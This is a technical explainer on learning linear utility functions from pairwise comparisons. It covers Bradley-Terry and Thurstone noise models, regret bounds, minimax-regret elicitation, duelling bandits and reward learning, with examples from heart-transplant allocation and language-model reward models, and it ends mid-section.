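# Learning a reusable human value function from pairwise comparisons

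## Utility functions and what a comparison reveals about them

A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, with higher scores for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe what people value, and engineers use them to tell an automated system what to aim for. Few people could write down their own. Someone who has never thought about how many miles of transport a year of life is worth couldn't give a number, but can usually look at two outcomes and pick the better one. This kind of choice is called a pairwise comparison, and preference elicitation turns the answers into a utility function. Each answer provides only one bit of information about a function made up of many numbers, and some facts about the function can't be determined from any number of answers.

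### Outcomes, options and weights

An outcome profile describes one possible result as a list of numbers, one for each thing people care about. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses six numbers to describe the US system for allocating donor hearts: the years of life gained per heart, the share of untransplanted patients who survive a year on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a heart within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the miles a heart travels.

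A policy is a rule for making decisions, here about which patient gets which heart, and each policy produces a profile. The option set is the set of profiles that the available policies can produce. Because it changes with donor supply, patients and clinical practice, Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical profiles, which current policies may not be able to produce. The query domain is the range of outcomes that a person may have to compare.

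The simplest useful utility function is linear:

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the profile, d is the number of objectives, and w is the vector of weights, one for how much each objective counts. The designer defines every objective so that more is better, for example by reversing the sign of miles, so no weight needs to be negative. The designer can also make the weights sum to 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no comparison.

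A weight can be interpreted only relative to the scale of its objective. Zilberstein and colleagues put each objective on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights they learned from 26 participants averaged 0.37 for life years and 0.04 for distance. Going from the bottom to the top of the life-years scale therefore counts about nine times as much as doing the same for distance. If the distance scale had covered a wider range of miles, the same values would have produced a larger weight for distance.

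A linear utility function makes the strong assumption that a gain of 0.1 on one objective is worth the same to a person whatever its starting value and whatever the values of the other objectives. This rules out diminishing returns and interactions, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives as reasons to use non-linear forms. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) write u(x) = w·φ(x), where φ is a known function that converts the raw description x into features before the weights w are applied.

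### What one answer does

Suppose a person compares x with y and prefers x. If their utility is linear and the answer is free of error, then w·x is larger than w·y, which is the same as

w·(x − y) > 0

The profiles are known, so the inequality constrains the unknown weights w. The weight vectors for which w·(x − y) = 0 lie on a plane, and the answer eliminates every weight vector on one side of it.

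With two objectives, the weights sum to 1, so w₁ determines both, and the possible weight vectors form a line segment from w₁ = 0 to w₁ = 1. Profile x = (0.8, 0.3) is 0.3 better than y = (0.5, 0.7) on objective 1 and 0.4 worse on objective 2. Preferring x means that 0.3w₁ > 0.4(1 − w₁), or w₁ > 4/7 (about 0.57), which rules out the part of the segment below that value. A new pair that differs by +0.2 and −0.6 would cut the segment at 0.75, within the remaining part.

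With three objectives, the segment becomes a triangle. Each corner represents a person who cares about only one objective, and the centre represents one who weighs all three equally. A comparison divides the triangle along a straight line. Take x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and y = (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), where x is better by 0.4 on objective 1 and worse by 0.2 and 0.4 on objectives 2 and 3. The line crosses the side between corners 1 and 2 where w₁ is one third, and the side between corners 1 and 3 at its midpoint. If a person prefers x, their weights must lie in the piece at corner 1, which is a third of the triangle's area. If they prefer y, their weights lie in the other two thirds. Further answers cut the remaining region to a smaller polygon, and every point inside it is consistent with all of the person's answers so far. Six objectives work the same way, but the region is five-dimensional and can't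 be drawn. A query algorithm chooses where to make the next cut.

A comparison rules out no weights if x is at least as good as y on every objective, because the line then misses the interior of the triangle and the answer is certain beforehand. Only the difference x − y enters the inequality, so two pairs with different profiles but the same differences constrain the weights in the same way. Answers about hypothetical profiles therefore carry over to real ones, as long as linearity holds.

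A participant in the heart study could also answer "too close to call". Taken literally, this answer means that the weights lie exactly on the line. Zilberstein and colleagues also analyse a tolerant version, in which an answer may be off by up to a margin δ. A preference for x then means only that w·(x − y) is at least −δ, and "too close to call" means that it lies between −δ and δ. In the two-objective example with δ = 0.05, preferring x leaves every w₁ from 0.5 upwards, and "too close to call" leaves the stretch from 0.5 to about 0.64. The margin makes the estimate of the weights somewhat less precise, but without it one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

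### Answers that vary

People make mistakes and contradict themselves when they compare things. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency for measurement. An observer who compares the same two handwriting samples several times does not always choose the same one, so Thurstone supposed that each sample evokes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the order of the impressions flips, so the proportion of times the observer chooses each sample measures the distance between the values.

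In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, where all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, the distance between two items is √2 times the normal deviate of the proportion of times the observer picks one over the other (the number of standard deviations that cuts off that share of a bell curve). If the observer picks one item 76% of the time, the two are about one unit apart, where a unit is the spread of a single impression. Thurstone acknowledged that the scale is an artificial construct. It has no natural zero or unit, so in his more general versions he took one item's position as the zero and the spread of its impressions as the unit.

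The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952. Bradley's own interest came from sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and no measuring scale exists. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the earliest version, a 1929 treatment of chess. Each item has a positive worth π, and the chance that i beats j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Writing u for the logarithm of the worth gives the form in use today:

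P(person chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

The probability of choosing the option with higher utility depends only on the gap in utility between the two options. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. At a gap of 5 the probability is already above 99%, so a larger gap can raise it only slightly.

Ge and colleagues place both models in one family, in which the person adds random noise to the true utilities and reports which total is larger. The model is Bradley-Terry if the noise in the difference between the totals follows a logistic curve, and Thurstone's if it follows a Gaussian curve. Bradley found that the two give very similar results in applications.

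Fitting the model means finding the utilities under which the recorded answers were most probable. For linear utility, let xₖ be the profile the person chose in comparison k and yₖ the one they turned down. The likelihood is the product, over all comparisons, of

1 / (1 + e^−w·(xₖ − yₖ))

and the fitted weights are those that make the product as large as possible. In practice one maximises the sum of the logarithms, which has no false peaks to get stuck on. If someone faces one pair ten times and chooses x seven times, the best-fitting gap is the one that predicts 70%, which is the logarithm of 7/3, or 0.85. The same calculation trains reward models, the neural networks that score the replies of a language model: *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

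In a taste test in Bradley's chapter, the fitted model predicts the result of a comparison nobody made. Tasters made 372 comparisons among four variations of a product, but never compared variations 3 and 4 with each other. The fitted worths of variations 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These predict that tasters choose 2 over 1 in 83% of comparisons, against 80% in the data, and 3 over 4 in 62%. The 62% figure comes entirely from comparisons involving the other variations, so it depends on the model being right. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model here.

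Such a fit still gives no information about a fifth variation. For that, utility has to depend on an item's attributes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of its attributes. This version combines the linear utility function with a theory of error.

If the weights sum to 1 and every objective runs from 0 to 1, no two profiles can differ by more than 1 in utility, so the Bradley-Terry formula can never predict a choice with more than about 73% confidence. Allowing more confident predictions requires either larger weights or a multiplier on the utility gap. The multiplier measures how consistently the person answers. If some weight vector agrees with every answer, increasing the multiplier always raises the likelihood, so no value is best for a perfectly consistent person. The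 cuts determine only the direction of the weight vector, and estimating its length requires the person to make some mistakes.

### What comparisons leave open

A patient may prefer full recovery to partial recovery and partial recovery to no change. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. If the patient answers without error and the outcomes are certain, any scores in the same order fit equally well, and repeating the questions adds no information.

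Assuming a linear form fixes the trade-offs between objectives, but it resolves this problem partly by assumption. Someone whose true score is the cube of w·x would answer every question about guaranteed outcomes exactly as someone whose score is w·x would. Their answers can differ when outcomes are uncertain. For example, they might choose between a profile with w·x = 0.5 for sure and an even chance of 0.2 or 0.7. The person with the linear score compares 0.5 with an average of 0.45 and takes the sure profile, while the person with the cubed score compares 0.125 with an average of 0.176 and takes the gamble.

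Noisy answers do contain information about the size of a utility gap, since people reverse their choices less often when the gap is larger, but the estimated size depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between two options is 6.9 times as large when people choose the same one 99.9% of the time as when they do so 73% of the time. Under the simplest version of Thurstone's model, it is about 5 times as large. Distinguishing the two models at such extreme probabilities would take thousands of repetitions of one question.

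A ranking is much less sensitive to assumptions about the noise. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) shows how to recover one without knowing the noise distribution, although items of nearly equal utility may be swapped. The method requires only a cap on the noise's variance and a broad condition on the distribution's shape, which the Gaussian and logistic distributions both meet.

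Even with the right noise curve, Bradley-Terry fixes utility only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every score, for example, leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. Analysts therefore set the constant by convention. Bradley makes the worths sum to 1, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to 0. The convention is harmless as long as chains of comparisons link all the items. But if the items fall into two groups that have never been compared with each other, each group has its own constant.

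This problem arises with language models. Labellers usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to only one prompt doesn't change any of the predicted probabilities. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no grounds for saying that a certain poem is better than a certain program. A neural network still gives each a score, but the difference between the scores reflects how the network happens to generalise.

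The constant for each prompt doesn't affect which reply to that prompt scores highest, because it is the same for all the candidates. It also doesn't affect training a language model to raise its average score over a fixed set of prompts, since the constants add the same total whatever the model does. It does matter for a cut-off such as "block every reply that scores below 2", because 2 may mean different things for different prompts.

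### Where sizes can come from

Almost any policy worth optimising has uncertain results, so knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose between policies. Suppose the patient with the three possible recoveries must choose between a treatment that is certain to bring partial recovery and one with an even chance of full recovery or no change. If full recovery scores 1 and no change scores 0, the second treatment has an expected utility of 0.5. It is clearly worse than the first if partial recovery scores 0.9, and clearly better if partial recovery scores 0.1, although the order of the outcomes is the same in both cases.

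The same need arises when a system must trade one case against another, even if no chance is involved. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two language models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B is better on the other two by 0.2 each. Counting wins favours B by two to one. They prove that no algorithm given only the winning reply on each prompt can pick the most preferred model in every case.

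Bradley-Terry infers the size of the difference between two options from how consistently people choose one over the other, but this consistency need not reflect how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with it, and nearly everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, from which nobody can compute a frequency. This objection is weaker, since a function of attributes pools evidence across pairs, much as Bradley's fit did for the two variations nobody had compared.

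The classical way to measure the size of a preference from pairwise choices is to compare lotteries. An interviewer asks a patient to choose between partial recovery for certain and a gamble that gives full recovery with probability p and no change otherwise, then varies p until the patient has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.8, partial recovery has a utility of 0.8 on a scale where no change is 0 and full recovery is 1. The method works only if people treat probabilities as expected-utility theory requires.

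Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, across more than 25,000 cases. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the replies. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices, so the amounts are more than noise. However, the test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label it had to predict, and the labellers never had to pay.

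Ratings can also give scores a reference point. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item at the threshold above which people judge favourably. Ratings and comparisons then both inform the same scale of scores. Shifting all the scores and the threshold together still would not change the fit to the data, but the gap between an item's score and the threshold now measures how far the item is from "good enough". If all prompts shared one threshold, it would also fix their separate constants relative to one another. However, people use rating scales differently, and many of the best items get the top mark, so their ratings do not distinguish them.

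The time a person takes to answer is a signal that requires no extra effort from them. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a decision is a random walk between two boundaries, one for each option. The walk drifts at a speed equal to the utility gap, and the first boundary it reaches determines the choice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a simple version of this model becomes exactly Bradley-Terry when one ignores the times. The times help most when the utility gap is so large that the choice is no longer informative. With boundaries one unit from the start, raising the gap from 3 to 6 halves the average decision time, but it moves the chance of the preferred answer only from 99.8% to practically 100%, a change no realistic survey would detect.

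Some evidence suggests that this works on real choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies the idea to an experiment in which people chose between rewards at different dates, and reports more accurate predictions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses it to estimate the average utility of labellers who disagree. But the spelling example is a problem for response times too. An obvious misspelling is quick to spot, so a fast answer may mean only that the choice was easy.

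## Choosing the best option and learning the function are different tasks

Suppose a person can have one of three options, each scored from 0 to 1 on two objectives: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.5, 0.5) or C (0.1, 0.7). They prefer A to B and A to C. This settles the choice, and no further question could improve it, but it settles rather little about their utility function. If the function is linear, with a weight w on objective 1 and 1 − w on objective 2, the utilities are

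u(A) = 0.2 + 0.7w
u(B) = 0.5
u(C) = 0.7 − 0.6w

Preferring A to B means that w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Preferring A to C means that w is above 5/13, or about 0.38, which already follows from the first preference. So w can still lie anywhere between 3/7 and 1, more than half of its range before the first question.

Now a fourth option, D (0.6, 0.6), becomes available. Its utility is 0.6 whatever the weight, so A is better only if w is above 4/7 (about 0.57). Someone with a weight of 0.5 prefers D (0.60 against 0.55 for A), while someone with a weight of 0.8 prefers A (0.76 against 0.60 for D). Both would have preferred A to B and A to C, so their earlier answers don't help us decide whether to offer A or D.

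One remedy is to ask about A and D directly. Another is to learn the weight. The remaining range is 0.571 wide, and a question that cuts it at 5/7 (about 0.714) halves it. The question can compare any two profiles where the first is 0.2 better on objective 1 and 0.5 worse on objective 2, such as (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.7). A person with a weight of 0.8 prefers the first, which shows that their weight is above 0.714. Three more questions show that it is below 0.857, above 0.786 and below 0.821. After four questions, the weight is known to lie between 0.786 and 0.821, a range of about 0.036.

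The midpoint of that range is at most 0.018 away from the true weight. Changing w by 0.01 changes the difference in utility between two options by at most 0.02, so a person who relies on the midpoint can lose at most 0.036 in utility on any choice between options scored on these scales, including options nobody has thought of yet. Asking directly about A and D takes a quarter of the effort, but the answer may not help when a fifth option is added.

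### How many questions a choice takes

Choosing the best of K options takes at most K − 1 comparisons if the answers are free of error. The person compares a current favourite with the next option and keeps the winner. Each comparison removes one option, so one remains after K − 1 comparisons. The number of objectives does not matter, because the person judges each option as a whole, and the utility function need not be linear. The procedure requires only consistent preferences, so that an option that lost to B would also lose to any option that beats B. A's wins over B and C therefore remain valid even if the person's utility function is curved, whereas a prediction about D from an estimated weight depends on the assumption of linearity.

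Comparing the options directly is efficient when the list is short. A committee choosing among five policies needs at most four answers from each member, while the number of questions needed to learn a weight vector grows with the number of objectives and the precision required.

But when the list of options is long, learning the function may take less work, even for a single choice. An allocation rule with ten settings that can each take ten values has ten billion versions, too many for anyone to compare one at a time. If utility is linear, a few dozen comparisons can be enough to estimate the weights well enough (the heart study needed about 40 per person), and a computer can then search for the best version.

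### What carries over to new options

Regret is the utility a person loses by getting the chosen option instead of the best one in the set. Low regret on one set is weak evidence of low regret on another. Suppose the true weight is 0.45 and the estimate is 0.95. On A, B and C the regret is zero, since both weights favour A. When D is added, the estimate still favours A, which is worth 0.515 to this person, 0.085 less than D. Suppose instead that the original set also contains an option (0.9, 0.8), which is at least as good as A, B and C on both objectives. Everyone would choose it, so the regret is zero before any questions are asked, even though the weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

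An accurate weight vector does carry over. Let w be the true vector and ŵ the estimate, and suppose the distance between them, ‖w − ŵ‖, is at most ε. The two vectors give a profile x utilities that differ by (w − ŵ)·x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so for any profile of length at most 1

|w·x − ŵ·x| ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ ‖x‖ ≤ ε

Zilberstein and colleagues take this step to turn a guarantee about weights into one about utilities. Getting from there to regret takes one more. Let x* be the truly best option in some set, and let x̂ be the option with the highest score under ŵ. The regret of taking x̂ splits into three parts:

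w·x* − w·x̂ = (w·x* − ŵ·x*) + (ŵ·x* − ŵ·x̂) + (ŵ·x̂ − w·x̂)

The first and last parts are at most ε each, and the middle part is never positive because x̂ has the highest score under ŵ, so the regret is at most 2ε. The derivation uses no fact about the option set except the length of its profiles, so the same bound holds for this year's policies and next year's.

In the example, the midpoint estimate is off by at most 0.018 on each of the two weights, so it is at most 0.025 away from the true weights. All four options' profiles have a length below 1, so the general bound is 0.051. This is looser than the 0.036 found directly, because the derivation allows for profiles that point in opposite directions, which is impossible when no scores are negative.

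The bound weakens in practice for two reasons. First, with six objectives that each run from 0 to 1, a profile can be as long as √6, or about 2.45, which raises the bound to 4.9ε. Second, an optimiser may not find the option with the highest score under ŵ. If the option it finds scores γ lower, the middle part can be as large as γ, and the bound becomes 2ε + γ.

### Where the two tasks meet

If the option set is rich enough, choosing the best option amounts to learning the weights. Suppose the options are all the profiles of length 1 with no negative entries, and the weight vectors are rescaled to length 1 too. The best option for a person with weight vector w is then the profile w, because its utility is w·w = 1 and every other option has a lower utility.

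If someone chooses the profile ŵ instead, the regret is 1 − ŵ·w. Because both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2ŵ·w, and so

regret = ½ ‖ŵ − w‖²

Zilberstein and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the regret of a choice equals half the square of the largest weight error that the answers still allow.

Regret grows with the square of the weight error, so a small regret is weak evidence that the weights are accurate. A regret of 0.01 still allows a weight error of √0.02, or 0.14. For example, a person who weighs the two objectives equally has w = (0.71, 0.71), and the profile (0.8, 0.6) gives them 0.99 out of a possible 1. Used as a weight vector, (0.8, 0.6) puts 4/7 of the weight on objective 1, which is where A and D tie. Someone who relied on it might well pick A, and the person would then lose 0.07 on the same scale, seven times the 0.01 they lose with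 the profile itself.

The sphere offers a slightly different option for every slightly different weight vector. A small error in the weights therefore moves the choice a short way along the surface, and utility hardly changes close to the best point. Regret on the sphere has to fall to 0.00125 to guarantee a weight error of no more than 0.05. A list of separate options has gaps, so a small error in the weights can switch the choice to a very different option.

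### Minimax regret and robust questions

Much of the work on preference elicitation aims at a single decision and measures progress by regret. In 2004, Craig Boutilier and colleagues applied a method called minimax regret to auctions in which the buyer cares about more than price. For each option x, the method finds the largest regret that x could have under any weight vector the answers still allow:

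MR(x) = max over w of [ (max over y of w·y) − w·x ]

It then recommends the option for which this number is smallest. In the four-option example, with w between 3/7 and 1, the worst case for A is w = 3/7, where D is better by 0.1, and the worst case for D is w = 1, where A is better by 0.3. The method recommends A, so the person loses at most 0.1.

The question that most improves this guarantee differs from the one that reveals most about the weight. Asking about A and D cuts the range at 4/7 and reduces the largest possible regret to zero whatever the answer. The halving question, which cuts the range at 5/7, also reduces it to zero if the weight is above 5/7. If the weight is below 5/7, the range halves but the guarantee does not improve, because A can still lose by 0.1 at one end of the range and D can still lose by 0.1 at the other.

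Like the cutting methods described earlier, minimax regret gives a bound after the questions are answered, but doesn't limit in advance how many questions it takes to reach a given bound. Zilberstein and colleagues adapted it to learning the function by measuring regret over the whole sphere. In simulations with six objectives, the adapted version needed more questions than their own algorithm to reach the same accuracy. This was a fair test of the adapted version, but it doesn't count against minimax regret for Boutilier's purpose, where the list of options is known and accuracy outside that list has no value.

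*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) goes further and chooses the whole list of questions based on the decision to be made. Its main case is housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any night and 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials have to weigh efficiency, such as fewer people returning to homelessness, against equity, such as giving most to those who need most. Surveys that ask for comparisons usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people, so the questions have to be chosen carefully.

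As in the heart study, the policies in the questions can differ from those the system may recommend. The method searches for the questions that would lead to the best recommendation if the person's answers were as unhelpful as possible. One version fixes all the questions beforehand, which suits paper questionnaires and studies that compare respondents. The other picks each question based on earlier answers. Both allow for inconsistent answers by capping the total size of the errors across all questions, so a person can be slightly wrong several times or badly wrong once.

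The "best" option can be the one with the smallest worst-case regret or the one with the highest guaranteed utility, and these criteria can favour different options. With w between 3/7 and 1, minimax regret favours A. But D gives a utility of 0.6 for certain, while A might give only 0.5, so maximising guaranteed utility favours D. Vayanos and colleagues show that switching between the two criteria also changes which questions are worth asking. On synthetic data, their questions led to better worst-case recommendations than earlier methods did.

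The last question leaves a region of possible weights, which an agency could apply to another list of policies. But the search skips questions about trade-offs that don't affect the recommendation for the current list, so the region may still be wide in the directions that matter for the next one.

### Duelling bandits

Machine-learning researchers have studied choosing from a fixed set mainly as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses repeatedly and gets noisy feedback. They call the options "arms", after the lever of a slot machine. In a duelling bandit, the algorithm picks two arms in each round and is told only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the basic version, where the unknown is a table of the probabilities that each arm beats each of the others.

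Regret means something different in this setting. The usual measure is the average amount by which the best arm's chance of beating each of the two arms in a round exceeds one half. If the best arm would beat one of them 90% of the time and the other 60%, the regret for that round is (0.4 + 0.1)/2, or 0.25. It is zero only when the algorithm pairs the best arm with itself, which means it has stopped learning. This measure suits a search engine, where each comparison also serves a user, and a poor pair of results serves that user badly. A weaker measure counts only the better of the two arms, which suits a recommender system whose user takes the preferred item.

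An alternative goal is to find the best arm in as few comparisons as possible, counting every comparison equally. This is closer to preference elicitation, since showing someone a bad hypothetical policy does no harm. Many algorithms look for the best arm until they are nearly certain of it, then show it for the remaining rounds. If the chance of choosing the wrong arm is at most 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, and the loss in each round is at most 1, then such mistakes add no more than about 1 to the expected total loss.

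Noisy answers can require far more than the K − 1 comparisons needed in the error-free case. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one. It implies that about 185 independent comparisons are needed to establish with 95% confidence which of two arms wins more often if the true split is 60 to 40, and about 18,400 if it is 51 to 49. A website can collect that many from its visitors, but a housing official can't answer the same question 185 times, and the repeated answers would hardly be independent anyway. There may also be no best arm, because the probabilities can form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

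The table doesn't help with options outside it. If D is added to A, B and C, the algorithm has to estimate three new probabilities, and the results among A, B and C tell it nothing about them. Bandits with features remove this limitation. In *Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Chen and Frazier, 2017), each option has a known list of attributes, and its utility depends on these attributes and an unknown preference vector. A result for one pair of options therefore gives information about other pairs.

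Their algorithm divides the possible preference vectors into cells, where all the vectors in a cell rank the arms in the same order. A, B and C can be ordered in six ways, but linear utility allows only four of them, and the boundaries between the cells lie at weights of 1/3, 5/13 and 3/7. All weights above 3/7 belong to one cell, with the order A, B, C, so the single answer that A is better than B identifies the cell. Assuming linearity therefore makes the question about A and C at the start of this section unnecessary. Because answers are noisy, the algorithm scores cells instead of ruling them out, giving a cell a point for each result that agrees with its order. It then compares the best arm of the top-scoring cell with the best arm of the highest-scoring cell that has a different best arm.

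Chen and Frazier prove that the expected total regret, on the weaker measure, stays below a fixed bound however long the process runs. In the worst case, that bound grows exponentially with the number of arms. In simulations with few arms, the algorithm did better than the benchmarks.

Even so, the algorithm only has to find the arm that is best in the person's cell. It doesn't have to locate the person's weight within that cell. When D is added, the cell above 3/7 splits at 4/7 into one part where D is best and another where A is best. Every past result among A, B and C fits both parts equally well.

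*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) extends the approach from linear utility functions to very general classes, and allows large or infinite option sets. In each round, its algorithm picks the pair that maximizes the sum of both options' estimated utilities and the uncertainty about the difference between those utilities. The uncertainty term is zero when an option is paired with itself, so including it favors informative comparisons, particularly early on.

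Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers provide little information about the size of a large gap in utility. Many earlier regret bounds therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of utilities and exceeds 22,000 if utilities run from −5 to 5. The main result of Ben Yahmed and colleagues removes this factor from the leading term of the bound, though not from a smaller one. They conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct observations of reward. But the algorithm still aims for low regret on a given option set, and how much of the utility function it learns depends on that set. It must learn nearly all of the function on something like the sphere, but very little on A, B and C.

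### The case for asking only what the decision needs

A system that learns the whole utility function will ask some questions about trade-offs it never has to make. If all feasible policies have the same effect on an objective, that objective's weight doesn't affect the choice between them, so asking about it wastes the person's time.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this objection. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function scores each situation and plays the role of the utility function. Here the system doesn't know that function and has to ask a person about it. Most earlier methods try to learn the reward equally well everywhere. Lindner and colleagues show why this is wasteful with the example of a robot that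 fetches food in a small grid and has time for only four steps. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can ask how much the person likes each. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn, and the robot needs to ask two questions instead of four.

The general method keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, draws several plausible functions from it, and works out a good policy for each. It then finds the two candidate policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and selects the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference. It does not use questions to distinguish policies that are certain to do about equally well, since choosing the wrong one would lose little reward.

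In all the experiments, a computer with a hidden reward function answered the questions in place of a person. In 10 × 10 grids with randomly placed walls and objects, the method found better policies than the other methods did from the same number of questions, whether the questions asked for the reward of single squares or for comparisons. It also did better in a driving simulation with comparisons of whole trajectories, but only slightly better than a method that chose questions only to gain the most information about the reward.

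The largest gains came when simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot, against 11.8 to 13.3 for the other methods, and 2.2 for a four-legged robot, against 15 to 17.5. These questions asked for ratings of short clips, so the figures don't show how well comparisons would have worked. The policies were much better, although the learned reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall than those of the other methods. This is direct evidence that questions can be good for choosing the best option without being equally good for learning the function.

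The final test was closest to how engineers train reward models. A neural network learned from 1,400 comparisons of clips in eight standard movement tasks. Lindner and colleagues report that their method learned faster on average, but the results varied by task. It was clearly better for a one-legged hopping robot, about equal for a two-legged walker, and worse than choosing questions at random for a running robot called HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours of computing, compared with 20 for the alternatives, because it must keep training the candidate policies. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how much human answers cost.

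The saving disappears if the options change so that the skipped questions matter. Suppose removing a wall from the food grid lets the robot reach the pear if it gives up the cherry. The robot then needs the two answers it skipped, for a total of four, the same as if it had asked about everything at the start. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for a single environment, and that it may not be the best way to learn a reward function that has to work in others. They suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a range of likely environments, which requires some idea of what those environments will be.

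Postponing a question can still save effort, because the question may never be needed. In the four-option example, asking about A and D when D arrives takes one question, while learning the weight in advance takes four. The direct answer is valid whatever the form of the person's utility function. If utility is linear, the answer also narrows the weight's range for later choices, either to between 3/7 and 4/7 or to between 4/7 and 1. A system that keeps every answer, and asks again only when a new option arrives and the earlier answers don't settle the choice, will gradually learn the parts of the function that have mattered for choices.

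This works only while somebody is available to answer questions. A person can answer a question about a single new policy, but an optimiser may score millions of candidate policies in one run, too many to ask a person about each one.

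## What form of function can be learned

A table of scores gives no information about a new option, such as a fifth variation in Bradley's taste test, so a reusable utility function has to depend on an option's attributes. But that isn't enough by itself, because a function that agrees with all the answers so far will still agree with them after any change to its value at a profile that no question has included. The answers therefore constrain the utility of a new profile only through an assumption about how the utilities of different profiles are related.

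Monotonicity is the mild assumption that utility never falls when an objective improves. Under this assumption, a person who prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.2) must also prefer (0.6, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.1), because (0.6, 0.6) is better than (0.5, 0.5) on both objectives and (0.8, 0.1) is worse than (0.9, 0.2) on both. But monotonicity doesn't determine how (0.4, 0.9) compares with any of these profiles.

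### Why monotonicity is too weak

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that monotonicity alone is too weak an assumption to make learning efficient when there are many objectives. They consider two people and look for the profile of length 1, with no negative entries, that has the highest total utility. Any procedure that finds this profile with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of monotone utilities needs, in the worst case, a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Learning both utility functions exactly is at least as hard, because anyone who knew them could work out the best profile.

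The proof uses profiles that have the same positive value on half of the objectives and zero on the rest. With four objectives, two entries are 0.71 and two are 0, which gives six such profiles. Six objectives give 20 such profiles, 20 objectives give 184,756, and 40 objectives give about 138 billion. Each profile has length 1, and raising one entry without lowering another would make it longer. So no other profile of length 1 is at least as good on every objective, and monotonicity doesn't restrict which of these profiles a person likes. For any collection of them, some monotone function gives utility 1 to the profiles in the collection and 0 to every other profile of length 1.

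Now suppose each person likes their own collection. The total utility reaches 2 only at a profile that both like, so finding the best profile also reveals whether the two collections overlap. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness, and have proved that two people who each hold a subset of N items must exchange an amount of information proportional to N to find out reliably whether they share an item. Here N is the number of profiles, which grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A question with three possible answers yields at most 1.58 bits, so the number of questions must grow exponentially too.

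The theorem covers only exact solutions, but the construction also rules out some approximate ones. The highest total is 2 if the collections overlap and at most 1 if they don't, so a procedure that guaranteed more than half of the highest total would also solve set disjointness. A weaker guarantee might still be possible. The proof relies on utilities that jump from 0 to 1 at isolated points, so it doesn't apply to people whose utility changes gradually. With the six objectives of the heart study, the construction has only 20 profiles, which a person could go through one by one. The result is a good reason to assume more than monotonicity when there are many objectives, but it doesn't give a reason to choose linearity over other assumptions.

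### Linear functions and thresholds

A linear function needs little data, because with six objectives it has only five free weights. It can also score any profile, even one very different from those in the questions. But the scores depend on the assumption that each objective has a constant worth per unit. If that assumption is false, no true weights exist for the estimate to approach, and the earlier bound on regret no longer applies.

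Suppose a person cares about improvements on objective 2 only above a threshold of 0.5:

u(x) = x₁ + 2 · max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

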